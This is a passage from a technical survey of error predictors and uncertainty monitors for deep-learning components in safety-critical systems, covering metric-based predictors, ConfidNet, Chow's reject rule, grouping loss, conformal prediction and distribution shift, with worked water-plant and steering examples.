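Labels therefore change mostly where the two highest scores are close, and the original output already shows how close they are. Counting the changes adds information only if the scores of wrong outputs move further than those of correct outputs that started with the same scores. On ordinary images they hardly did. When Kalita and Singh added label stability to a logistic regression on confidence and the gap between the scores, AUROC rose by only 0.001, although measuring stability took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run. Label stability was more useful on noisy images and on images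 manipulated by an attacker, where confidence is misleading. The inequality also holds for dropout runs, because dropout also shifts the scores, but the measurements cover only altered images.

Gogulapati's results were similar. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.9230, and a logistic regression on confidence and entropy had 0.9235.

Combining metrics helped more in MetaDetect, which checks networks that draw boxes around objects in images. Schubert and colleagues gave the error predictor at least 46 metrics for each box, including its size, its shape and the number of overlapping candidate boxes the network had discarded. For one network on road scenes from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, AUROC rose from 0.918 with the network's own score to 0.964 with all these metrics. Adding 20 more metrics from Monte Carlo dropout made no difference.

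Schubert and colleagues also compared types of model on a related task, predicting how well each box overlaps the real object. The table gives R², the share of the variation in overlap that each model explained, for the same network at two settings, the lower of which lets more doubtful boxes through. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

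| Boxes included | Model | Network's score only | All metrics without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.5 | Linear regression | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Score of at least 0.5 | Gradient boosting | 0.397 | 0.449 |
| Score of at least 0.1 | Linear regression | 0.713 | 0.759 |
| Score of at least 0.1 | Gradient boosting | 0.714 | 0.777 |

The choice of metrics mattered more than the choice of model. Gradient boosting did no better than a linear model, or did worse, when given a single metric, and outperformed it only when given many. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) also found gradient boosting better than linear models for street scenes, and slightly better than a small neural network. For a classifier with two or three closely related metrics, it is sensible to start with a simple threshold. A learned boundary is worth the extra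 labels only if it does better on held-out data.

### Access to the input and the inner layers

An error predictor that receives only metrics cannot distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer, but one that receives more information could. For example, a predictor that also receives the plant's 51 values might learn that a "normal" prediction is often wrong when the reported level in the first tank falls while water flows in and none flows out. But it can learn this only if the labelled data contain such errors.

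Giving the second model the raw input does not always improve its predictions. Lahlou and colleagues tested error predictors for systems that choose their own new training examples. The input alone was not enough for reliable estimates, and adding it to metrics such as variance improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. In a medical imaging study, *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection* (2022), a second classifier did about as well with features of the image and the lesion's outline as with uncertainty metrics.

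The inner layers of the base model can predict its failures much better than its outputs can. Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, studied VGGT, a network that takes photographs of a scene and calculates where the cameras were. VGGT failed on 35 per cent of 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs. Its own confidence predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.797, and a classifier given all its outputs reached 0.777. A logistic regression on one of the last inner layers reached 0.935. They always tested the regression on categories of image missing from its training data.

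The inner layer also exposed many confident errors. In the half of the pairs with the highest confidence, 12.2 per cent still failed. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.900 on this half, compared with 0.699 for confidence.

The difference may be so large because VGGT's confidence describes individual points in the scene, while the failures concern camera positions. An ordinary classifier's confidence refers directly to the predicted label, which leaves less room for improvement. When Gogulapati added a single number from an inner layer, the distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class, AUROC fell from 0.9235 to 0.8814. A distance discards most of the information in the layer, whereas Srinivasan and Nordström's predictor used 128 numbers. Reading an inner layer also requires access that a supplier may not provide.

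### ConfidNet

The idea of learning to recognize errors predates deep learning's current success. Corbière and colleagues cite a 2004 classifier that separated correct from incorrect machine translations. Their error predictor, ConfidNet, is a small neural network that takes the output of the base model's second-to-last layer as input.

ConfidNet learns to estimate the true class probability, which is the probability that the base model assigns to the correct label. If this is above 1/2, the base model's label must be right, since no other class can have a higher probability. With *K* classes, a value below 1/*K* means the label must be wrong, because at least one other class has a higher probability. In the plant example with three classes, the confident error has a true class probability of 0.02, well below 1/3, even though its prediction confidence is 0.97. The hesitant error has 0.44,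 which lies between the two limits, so this value alone doesn't determine whether the label is right.

Nobody knows the correct label while the system is running, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the inner layer. Corbière and colleagues first trained five new layers to minimize the squared difference between the estimate and the actual value. They then adjusted a separate copy of the base model's earlier layers for the same purpose, leaving the base model unchanged.

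The benefit varied with the task. For a simple network that recognized handwritten digits, AUPR rose from 37.7 per cent with prediction confidence to 57.4 per cent with ConfidNet. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 45.4 to 49.9 per cent. A later version of the work, Corbière, Thome and colleagues' *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports a mean AUROC over five CIFAR-10 runs of 0.921 for ConfidNet and 0.912 for prediction confidence.

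Training ConfidNet on "right" and "wrong" labels instead of true class probability worked less well, with an AUPR of 48.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. This is probably because true class probability varies even among correct outputs, so the network can learn from every example when errors are scarce. In *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, Tsiligkaridis (2020) later changed the training to account for the imbalance between correct outputs and errors, and reported further improvements.

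Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the base model's own training data, rather than on held-out data as is usual. When they used a held-out tenth of the data instead, AUPR for the simple digit network dropped from 57.3 to 33.4 per cent. The base model was more than 97 per cent accurate, so the small held-out set contained no more errors than the training set. For the network with 100 classes, which made many more errors on new images, training on held-out data worked slightly better. Held-out errors are more realistic, but an error predictor may learn less from a few dozen of them than from a large training set.

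### What counts as wrong in regression

A steering angle is almost never exactly right, so engineers have to decide how large an error they can tolerate. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, call an output bad if its error exceeds a tolerance ε. They prove that the best possible detector flags an input *x* when

P(error > ε, given x) > γ

where γ is the operating point. This probability is unknown in practice, so a real detector has to estimate it.

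Ghalan and colleagues' limit of 0.84 degrees could serve as the tolerance for their simulated car. If the steering errors in one bend follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.74 degrees, about 26 per cent of them exceed the tolerance. In a second bend with the same standard deviation, where the network steers 0.5 degrees too far to the left on average, about 36 per cent do. With γ at 30 per cent, the ideal detector would flag only the second bend. A predictor given only the standard deviation could not distinguish the two bends.

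Altieri and colleagues point out that no detector can do better than chance if large errors are equally likely for every input.

The tolerance also determines how common errors are. VGGT failed on 64 per cent of the pairs when the tolerance was 10 pixels, but on only 25 per cent when it was 100 pixels. The inner-layer predictor's AUROC stayed between 0.911 and 0.935.

Applying a tolerance to each output separately is still a simplification for a moving machine, because it ignores how long an error lasts. By Ghalan and colleagues' formula, one steering command that is off by 2 degrees moves the car less than 2 centimetres sideways before the next command arrives, but a smaller error that persists can take it out of its lane. Engineers can also train the second model to predict the size of the error, as Lahlou and colleagues do, and choose the tolerance later.

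### Choosing the operating point

A lower warning threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If *a* is the harm from a false alarm and *m* is the harm from a missed error, flagging an output is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong exceeds a / (a + m). For example, if a missed error is 19 times as harmful as a needless stop, the system should flag every output with more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. This rule depends on accurate probabilities, so it can fail if engineers have balanced the training data without correcting the probabilities to account for it.

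Another approach is to set the threshold according to how many alarms people can handle. *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (2020) considers only outputs that report no anomaly and uses a development set to find the threshold that marks a chosen fraction of them as uncertain. This would suit a plant where the main worry is a missed attack and an operator can make only a limited number of checks.

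A third option is to limit the error rate among accepted outputs. Gogulapati's entropy rule had to keep this rate below 5 per cent with a statistical safety margin, which is why the observed rate was only 2.05 per cent. Conformal prediction also uses held-out data to set thresholds, with a guarantee that holds provided future data resemble the held-out data.

### False alarms when errors are rare

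Even an error predictor with good scores can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a base model produces 100,000 outputs, 1 per cent of which are wrong, and the error predictor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 900 of the 1,000 errors, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 correct outputs. Only 900 of the 5,850 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are right.

The general formula, with *e* as the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* as recall and *f* as the false-alarm rate, is

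precision = r·e / (r·e + f·(1 − e))

The table keeps recall and the false-alarm rate the same and changes only how often the base model is wrong.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

AUROC would be the same in all three rows, so it doesn't show how often an operator will respond to a false alarm. Tests on difficult data don't show this either. At one operating point, Srinivasan and Nordström's predictor caught 87.6 per cent of VGGT's failures with a precision of 78.9 per cent, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 13 per cent. On another collection of photographs, with a somewhat different definition of failure, VGGT failed on only 1.7 per cent of pairs. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same there, only about 11 per cent of the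 alarms would be correct.

Withholding the flagged outputs can still be worthwhile. With a 1 per cent error rate, 94,150 of 100,000 outputs get through and 100 of those are wrong, so the remaining error rate is about 0.11 per cent. Whether that justifies the interruptions depends on the machine. The water plant records one set of values per second, so it would have a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. A steering network that issues five commands a second would have one every four seconds. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to about 0.9 per cent for half of the alarms to be right at the same recall.

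## What mathematics guarantees and what it rules out

If engineers knew the true chance that each output was wrong, they could withhold every output whose chance of error exceeded a single cut-off, and no other method would do better. Real error predictors estimate this chance from a few metrics, using recorded data, and there are mathematical limits on how good such estimates can be.

### The reject option

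In a model that Chow published in 1970, a system pays a fixed price *m* for each error it passes on and a smaller price *c* for each output it withholds. If r(x) is the true chance that the output for input *x* is wrong, passing it on costs r(x)·m on average and withholding it costs *c*. The system should therefore withhold the output when

r(x) > c / m

Each output is a separate decision, so choosing the action with the lower loss each time minimizes the total loss. This is the earlier rule for choosing an operating point, except that the loss from a rejection now applies whether the output is right or wrong.

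Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that people often cannot put a number on how bad a rejection is. People may instead prefer to cap the error rate among accepted outputs and accept as many as possible, or to require that a certain share of outputs be accepted and minimize the errors among them. Franc and colleagues proved that a cut-off on r(x) is optimal for these goals too, even if the base model is poor, although the system may have to choose at random which outputs exactly at the cut-off to accept.

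Suppose 600 outputs each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 300 have a 5 per cent chance and 100 have a 40 per cent chance. If at most 2 per cent of the accepted outputs may be wrong, the system can accept the 600 safest outputs and a random 200 of the 300. The expected number of errors is then 6 + 10 = 16 in 800 outputs, or 2 per cent. The cut-off is 5 per cent rather than 2 because the safest outputs lower the average error rate.

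For a given share of accepted outputs, the order of the scores alone determines which outputs are accepted. A perfect order would put every correct output ahead of every error. In Gogulapati's final test, the number of correct labels exceeded the number of outputs the entropy rule accepted, so a perfect order would have let no errors through, instead of 2.05 per cent. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls this shortfall the selective-classification gap and attributes it to labels that the input does not fully determine, a base model that is too weak, a score that orders outputs badly, chance variation in small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Rescaling the scores, for example by changing every 0.97 to 0.90, makes them match actual accuracy better but leaves their order unchanged, so it does little to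 close the gap.

Chow's rule also stops being optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*. Suppose a confidence of 0.9 means a 5 per cent chance of error when the plant's classifier returns "normal", but a 30 per cent chance when it returns "attack". A single confidence threshold would accept both predictions or reject both. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections on remote-sensing images.

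### The ceiling on what metrics can reveal

An error predictor that receives only metrics cannot distinguish two outputs with the same metrics. Suppose 1,000 outputs of the plant's classifier all have a confidence of 0.97 and a variation ratio of 0, and 10 of them are wrong. The predictor can pass all 1,000 and miss the 10 errors, or flag all 1,000 and raise 990 false alarms. Flagging a random half would catch about 5 errors and raise about 495 false alarms. A more flexible predictor would also do no better than chance within this group, because it would receive the same metrics.

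A predictor that also receives the plant's sensor readings might do better. Suppose in 25 of the 1,000 cases the reported level in the first tank falls while water flows in and none flows out, and all 10 errors are among these 25. The predictor could then flag only those 25 outputs, catching every error with 15 false alarms.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this problem under the name "grouping loss". A predictor that gives all 1,000 outputs a 1 per cent chance of error is perfectly calibrated, since 1 per cent of them are wrong. But the true chance is 0 for 975 of them and 40 per cent for the other 25. If *s* is the predicted chance, *c* the actual error rate among outputs with that prediction and *q* the true chance for an individual output, the average squared error splits into three parts:

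average of (s − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

In the example, this is 0 + 0.0039 + 0.0060 = 0.0099. The middle term is the grouping loss, and better calibration cannot reduce it. The last term would remain even if the predictor gave the true chance of error for every output, because nobody could tell which 10 of the 25 doubtful outputs are wrong.

Nobody knows *q* for real data, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide inputs with similar scores into regions and compare the observed rates in each. If a score of 0.7 corresponds to a rate of 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, the score does not reflect a difference between those inputs. The method subtracts the part of the estimate that comes only from combining slightly different scores. They found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language networks,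 notably under distribution shift. Engineers could run a similar check on an error predictor before use if they had enough labelled outputs from each region.

### Uncertain but correct

A correct output can also have high uncertainty. When the water level is on the border between normal and abnormal, even the best classifier may be wrong half the time. Withholding such outputs is sensible under Chow's rule, but half of the warnings will be false alarms, and no error predictor can distinguish them from the correct warnings.

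The problem is different when several answers are acceptable. A car approaching an obstacle in the middle of a wide road might pass on either side. If half the dropout runs return 5 degrees to the left and half 5 degrees to the right, the standard deviation is 5 degrees even though every run gives a safe angle. An error predictor that relies on variance would flag a good command. (If the system used the average of the runs, however, it would drive straight at the obstacle, and the warning would be justified.)

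The best recent measurements of this effect come from language models. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six uncertainty metrics on questions with one or several valid answers. For example, a question asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word could be answered with "anagram" or "dyslexia". High uncertainty was a good sign of error on clear questions but only a weak one on ambiguous questions. Giving the error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous improved its results.

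The metrics contained little information about ambiguity. For one language model and a set of often ambiguous questions, each metric detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, while a classifier using one of the model's inner layers reached 0.73. On a set of trivia questions, though, the classifier did no better than the metrics. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Tomov and others that metrics based on repeated runs or ensembles are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the data contain no ambiguity.

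### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that does not depend on the quality of the base model or its metrics. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels and limits how often the right one is missing. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use the inductive version, which trains the base model only once:

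1. Set aside some labelled data, the calibration set, and train the base model on the rest.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, which should be high when a label fits an input badly. One option is the highest probability among the other labels minus the probability of the label in question.
3. Compute this score for every calibration example with its correct label.
4. For a new input, compute the score for each possible label. The label's p-value is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high.
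5. Keep every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level α, such as 0.01.
6. If the set contains exactly one label, pass it on. If it contains several, raise an alarm. If it is empty, report that no label fits, which may mean that the input is unlike the training data.

The hesitant error from the plant has probabilities of 0.48 for A (normal), 0.44 for B (attack) and 0.08 for C (maintenance), which give scores of −0.04, 0.04 and 0.40. If 80, 60 and 5 of 1,000 calibration examples have scores at least that high, the p-values are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.005. At α = 0.01 the set contains A and B, so the monitor raises an alarm. At α = 0.07 it contains only A, so the monitor accepts the wrong label. At α = 0.10 the set is empty.

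The set is guaranteed to omit the correct label for at most a share α of inputs if the calibration data and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent examples from one unchanging source are always exchangeable. With 99 calibration examples and one new input, each with its correct label, the new input is as likely as any other to have the highest of the 100 scores, so the chance is 1 in 100. By the same argument, its chance of being among the two highest is 2 in 100, and so on. For an exact guarantee, the p-value has to count the new input as well, which adds 1 to both the number of high scores and the total. With 1,000 calibration examples, this changes a p-value by at most 0.001.

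The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, so a monitor with α = 0.01 could miss the right label in 0.5 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of rare ones, such as an overflowing tank. The monitor can also still miss confident errors. In the confident error with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, B scores 0.95. If only 2 of the 1,000 calibration examples score that high, the set contains only A, the monitor raises no alarm, and the error counts towards the permitted 1 per cent.

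### Tests on traffic signs and robot navigation

Boursinos and Koutsoukos checked the error rates on two datasets. One has 26,640 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The other has 5,456 readings from a wall-following robot that has 24 ultrasound sensors and chooses among four movements. They tested on a tenth of each dataset and divided the rest between training and calibration. The base models were right on 96.5 per cent of the test signs and 86.8 per cent of the test readings.

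The table gives results for three nonconformity scores. The neighbour count takes the 15 most similar training examples, as measured in an inner layer, and counts how many have a different label. The distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest example with the same label by the distance to the nearest one with another label. The margin is the score from the worked example. "Alarms" are sets with more than one label.

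| Data | Score | Errors, α = 1% | Alarms, α = 1% | Errors, α = 2% | Alarms, α = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Neighbour count | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | Distance ratio | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Margin | 0.9% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Robot | Neighbour count | 0.9% | 63% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| Robot | Distance ratio | 1.8% | 43.6% | 2.7% | 33.5% |
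| Robot | Margin | 0.7% | 58.6% | 1.3% | 46.7% |

The error rates are close to the chosen level, as the theory predicts. A few are above it, but the robot test used only about 546 readings, so an error rate of 1.8 per cent means about ten errors instead of the expected five or six, a difference that chance could explain.

The number of alarms is a bigger problem. The robot's base model was wrong 13.2 per cent of the time, so a monitor using the margin score had to raise alarms on at least 12.2 per cent of readings to bring the error rate down to 1 per cent. It raised them on 58.6 per cent. When Boursinos and Koutsoukos raised α until the alarms stopped, between 10 and 36 per cent of the robot's results were wrong, depending on the score.

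A low error rate can therefore be almost useless on its own. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2021) reports that some monitors for the robot had no errors because every set contained several labels. Outputs that don't trigger an alarm can also be wrong more often than α suggests, since the guarantee covers all sets, including those that do trigger one. One monitor in the 2020 tests had errors on 0.9 per cent of the robot's readings and alarms on 93.9 per cent. If all the errors were among the remaining 6.1 per cent, about one in seven of those outputs was wrong.

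Better scores reduce the number of alarms. The 2021 paper trained networks to place examples of the same class close together in an inner layer. With α at 2 per cent and a score based on the distance to the centre of each class, the robot's alarm rate fell from 55.9 to 13.4 per cent, with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. A related network in *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) raised alarms on 9 to 13 per cent of readings at α = 5 per cent, with error rates between 2.4 and 5.8 per cent.

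All these tests took the calibration and test data from the same recordings, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs in new conditions. Even when conditions stay the same, consecutive readings from a moving robot are not independent. Boursinos and Koutsoukos report that the method does worse on sequences, partly because a single frame may contain too little information for a confident label. They suggest taking more sensor readings until only one label remains.

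### What distribution shift breaks

Suppose an error predictor flags every output whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The table shows 1,000 made-up outputs from before a distribution shift and 1,000 from after it. The base model, error predictor and threshold stay the same.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Low-uncertainty outputs (accepted) | 900, of which 9 wrong | 700, of which 140 wrong |
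| High-uncertainty outputs (flagged) | 100, of which 40 wrong | 300, of which 150 wrong |
| Recall | 82% | 52% |
| Precision | 40% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 21% |
| Error rate among accepted outputs | 1% | 20% |

An operator who investigates only the warnings might conclude that the error predictor has improved, because 50 per cent of its warnings are now correct, up from 40 per cent. The harm comes from errors among the accepted outputs, which nobody checks. The only visible sign of a problem is that the rejection rate has tripled.

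The damage came from a change in the error rate among low-uncertainty outputs, not from the increase in uncertain inputs alone. If the error rates had stayed at 1 per cent for low-uncertainty outputs and 40 per cent for high-uncertainty ones, the new mix would have produced 7 errors among the 700 accepted outputs and 120 among the 300 flagged ones, and recall would have risen to 94 per cent.

The ceiling helps to explain how that can happen. In the earlier example, the reported level behaved strangely in 2.5 per cent of 1,000 outputs with identical metrics, and 40 per cent of those strange outputs were wrong, so the overall error rate was 1 per cent. If an ageing sensor makes the strange readings as common as the ordinary ones, the overall rate rises to half of 40 per cent, or 20 per cent. It rises because the mix of readings behind the metrics has changed, while the metrics and the chance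 of error for any particular set of readings have stayed the same.

Conformal prediction does not protect against this, because the new outputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. A monitor with α = 0.01 would keep using thresholds from the old data, with no guaranteed limit on its actual error rate.

### Confidence far from the training data

As mentioned earlier, networks of a common design are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in 2019, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The units of such a network add up their inputs and return the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a function known as ReLU. The proof has four steps:

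1. For any given input, each unit is either on (it returns its sum) or off (it returns 0). As long as no unit switches, every class score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs.
2. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, one for each pattern of units that are on and off.
3. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *t*. The point *tx* moves outwards along a straight line, which can enter each region only once. It must eventually reach a region that it never leaves.
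4. From then on, the score of class *i* is aᵢ + bᵢt, where aᵢ and bᵢ are constants. The class with the largest bᵢ pulls further and further ahead, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The only exceptions are ties for the largest bᵢ. Suppose the score for "normal" rises by 0.3 for each unit of *t*, the score for "attack" rises by 0.1, and the constants are equal. The network's confidence in "normal" is then 88 per cent at *t* = 10 and 99.995 per cent at *t* = 50. Dividing all the scores by a constant, as some calibration methods do, slows the rise in confidence but does not prevent it.

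The theorem also applies to each Monte Carlo dropout run and each ensemble member, because these are ReLU networks. Far from the data, nearly all of them will predict with high confidence, and the only remaining sign of error is that they may predict different labels.

The theorem does not specify how far away an input must be before confidence becomes high. Real sensors have a largest possible reading, such as white for a pixel, so a real input may never be far enough away. But overconfidence can also start close to the data. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) shows a network trained on two crescent-shaped groups of points. Its softmax confidence was low in the strip between the crescents and high almost everywhere else, including areas with no data.

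### Accuracy without labels

Engineers could still manage a shift if they could measure how much accuracy had fallen. Once a component is in use, however, they usually have many new inputs but no correct labels for them. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled inputs under every possible shift.

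The basic argument compares two imaginary plants that have the same training records, classifier and new sensor readings. The classifier labels every new reading correctly in the first plant but, because the sensors have drifted, wrongly in the second. Any method that uses only this shared information must give the same accuracy estimate for both plants. An estimate of 90 per cent is off by 10 percentage points in the first plant and by 90 in the second. An estimate of 50 per cent has the smallest worst-case error, but it is off by 50 points in both plants, which makes it useless.

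This applies equally to an error predictor, which would flag the same outputs in both plants. Garg and colleagues showed that accuracy can be determined only if some assumption about the shift also determines the probabilities of the correct labels for the new inputs. They also propose a practical estimate. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out outputs above it equals the model's accuracy on the held-out data, then takes the share of new outputs above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy. This works when the relationship between confidence and accuracy stays the same after the shift, but the theorem implies that this cannot be confirmed from the unlabelled data alone.

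### Reweighting the old data

One common assumption is that the inputs become more or less frequent but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Engineers can then give each calibration example a weight,

w(x) = (frequency of x in new data) / (frequency of x in old data)

and use the weighted examples to estimate error rates or compute conformal p-values. This needs unlabelled new inputs but no new labels.

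Reweighting would work for the 1,000 outputs with identical metrics. When the strange readings rise from 2.5 to 50 per cent of cases, each of the 25 old examples gets a weight of 20, and each of the other 975 gets a weight of about 0.51. The 10 errors then count as 200 out of 1,000, which gives the correct new error rate of 20 per cent. But because 25 examples have half of the total weight, the estimate is only about as reliable, by a standard formula, as one from 98 equally weighted examples.

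If the old data had contained no strange readings, there would have been nothing to reweight. The assumption also fails if the sensor's drift changes what a reading means. A reported level of 80 centimetres may have been safe when the sensor was accurate, but if the true level is now 86 centimetres, the same reading may need a different label.

Covariate shift is no guarantee of good predictions either. As Kotelevskii and colleagues explain, the best possible classifier for the old data remains the best for the new data, but a trained network may be a very poor approximation of it where training examples were scarce. Their own uncertainty measure adds a term for this scarcity. For two classes it is

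U(x) = min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) · τ(x)

where η is the estimated probability of one class and τ(x) is the typical error of that estimate. τ(x) is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples near *x*, so a quarter as many examples make it twice as large. Kotelevskii and colleagues proved that rejections based on a closely related measure approach Chow's optimum as the training data grow, provided that the data cover every input the system will meet.

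### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift, but it needs to learn soon after each prediction whether the set contained the right answer. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a version that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. After each step, it changes the level αₜ according to

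αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + s(α − eₜ)

where α is the target error rate, *s* is a small step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use α = 0.1 and s = 0.005. Each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The level holds steady when there is one miss for every nine successes.

The proof is short. Adding up all the changes over *T* steps shows that the difference between the actual error rate and the target equals the total change in the level divided by sT. The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 or below the set includes every answer and cannot miss, while at 1 or above it is empty and always misses. Therefore

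|actual error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + s) / (sT)

With a starting level α₁ of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The error rate is at most 11.8 per cent after 10,000 steps, but it could be as high as 28.1 per cent after 1,000, and the formula guarantees nothing for the first 181. A steering network that issues five commands a second takes about 36 seconds to complete 181 steps, while the simulated car in Ghalan and colleagues' calculation could leave its lane in under two seconds. The guarantee also allows clusters of errors, as long as periods with fewer errors offset them.

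Feedback is easier to get for some tasks than for others. A monitor that predicts a car's distance from an obstacle can measure the actual distance a moment later, but a water plant's classifier would need someone to say every second whether an attack was in progress. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the state of the system and the positions of obstacles without error. A drifting sensor would violate this assumption because the monitor would check its predictions against faulty readings.

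### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction needs no feedback during use. Engineers decide in advance how large a shift to allow for and make the sets larger to compensate. They can measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event changes. If this is at most *d*, a set that misses the right answer in at most α − *d* of cases before the shift will miss it in at most α of cases afterwards. For example, to keep misses to at most 10 per cent with *d* = 0.08, engineers would have to calibrate for 2 per cent, which means more alarms from the first day.

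This guarantee holds at each step, not only over a long run, but it fails if the shift exceeds *d*. In the table of 1,000 outputs, the base model's error rate rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent, so the total variation distance between the old and new data is at least 0.241. No robust method of this kind could guarantee an error rate below 24 per cent for that shift. Lin and colleagues compared a robust monitor with an adaptive one on simulated cars, with a target miss rate of at most 10 per cent. They estimated a shift of more than 0.1 in every setting, so no choice of *d* could have given the robust monitor a valid guarantee at that target.

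## Tests on recorded data

Replaying stored data is the cheapest way to test an error predictor, because nobody has to stop a plant or risk damaging a car. Engineers run the deep-learning component and the error predictor on labelled examples and count how many of the component's errors the predictor flags. Researchers can also compare several metrics on the same outputs. But the test examples usually come from the same recordings as the training examples, so these tests measure how well the warnings work in conditions similar to those in the training data.

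### NIRVANA and the choice of dropout rate

Catak and colleagues tested their method, NIRVANA, on four real datasets. According to Simula-COMPLEX, these came from a robot, the SWaT water plant, the KITTI road scenes and video conferencing. For each dataset, they ran a network repeatedly with dropout on, summarized the runs with metrics based on entropy and variance, and fed those metrics to a support vector machine.

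In tests on recorded data, the networks performed worse when their uncertainty was higher. An error predictor needs this relationship, but the relationship doesn't guarantee good enough warnings. Suppose the water plant's classifier makes 100 errors. In 90 of them, it gives similar probabilities to "normal" and "maintenance", and in the other 10 it labels an attack as "normal" with a confidence of 0.97. Uncertainty would be clearly related to error across the dataset, but the error predictor would miss all 10 attacks.

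Catak and colleagues also searched for the best dropout rate. A higher rate tends to make all outputs look more uncertain, so a useful rate is one that makes wrong outputs look much more uncertain than correct ones. For example, if average entropy is 0.10 nats for correct labels and 0.20 for wrong ones at a low rate, but 0.15 and 0.60 at a higher rate, the higher rate is probably more useful. Their tuning method lowered the uncertainty of correct outputs and raised that of wrong ones. Engineers who tune the rate this way need separate labelled data for the final test.

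A test on recorded data covers only the conditions in the recording, however carefully the data is split. In the SWaT recording, for example, every test day was recorded at the same plant, with the same sensors, within two weeks of the training data.

### Uncertain boxes in road images

An object detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian, so its errors include boxes in the wrong place as well as wrong labels. Catak, Yue and Ali (2021), in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much the boxes move between dropout runs. Their method, PURE, has four steps:

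1. Add dropout to a trained detector and run it 20 times on the same image.
2. Group boxes whose centres lie close together, on the assumption that they show the same object.
3. For each group, collect the 20 or so positions of each corner, draw the smallest convex shape around them and average the areas of the four shapes.
4. Average the result over all objects in the image.

If the detector places a box in nearly the same position every time, the areas are small. The grouping can go wrong in crowded scenes because it links boxes whose centres are within 100 pixels of each other, which is a large distance in KITTI images that are only 370 pixels high. Two parked cars 80 pixels apart could end up in the same group, and their corners would then seem to vary a lot even if the detector had located both perfectly.

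Catak and colleagues tested three detectors (YOLO, SSD300 and SSD512) on four image collections at nine dropout rates, which gave 108 combinations. For each combination, they calculated the correlation between uncertainty and overlap. Overlap is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. All 108 correlations were negative, as they should be if uncertainty predicts error, and all but two were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

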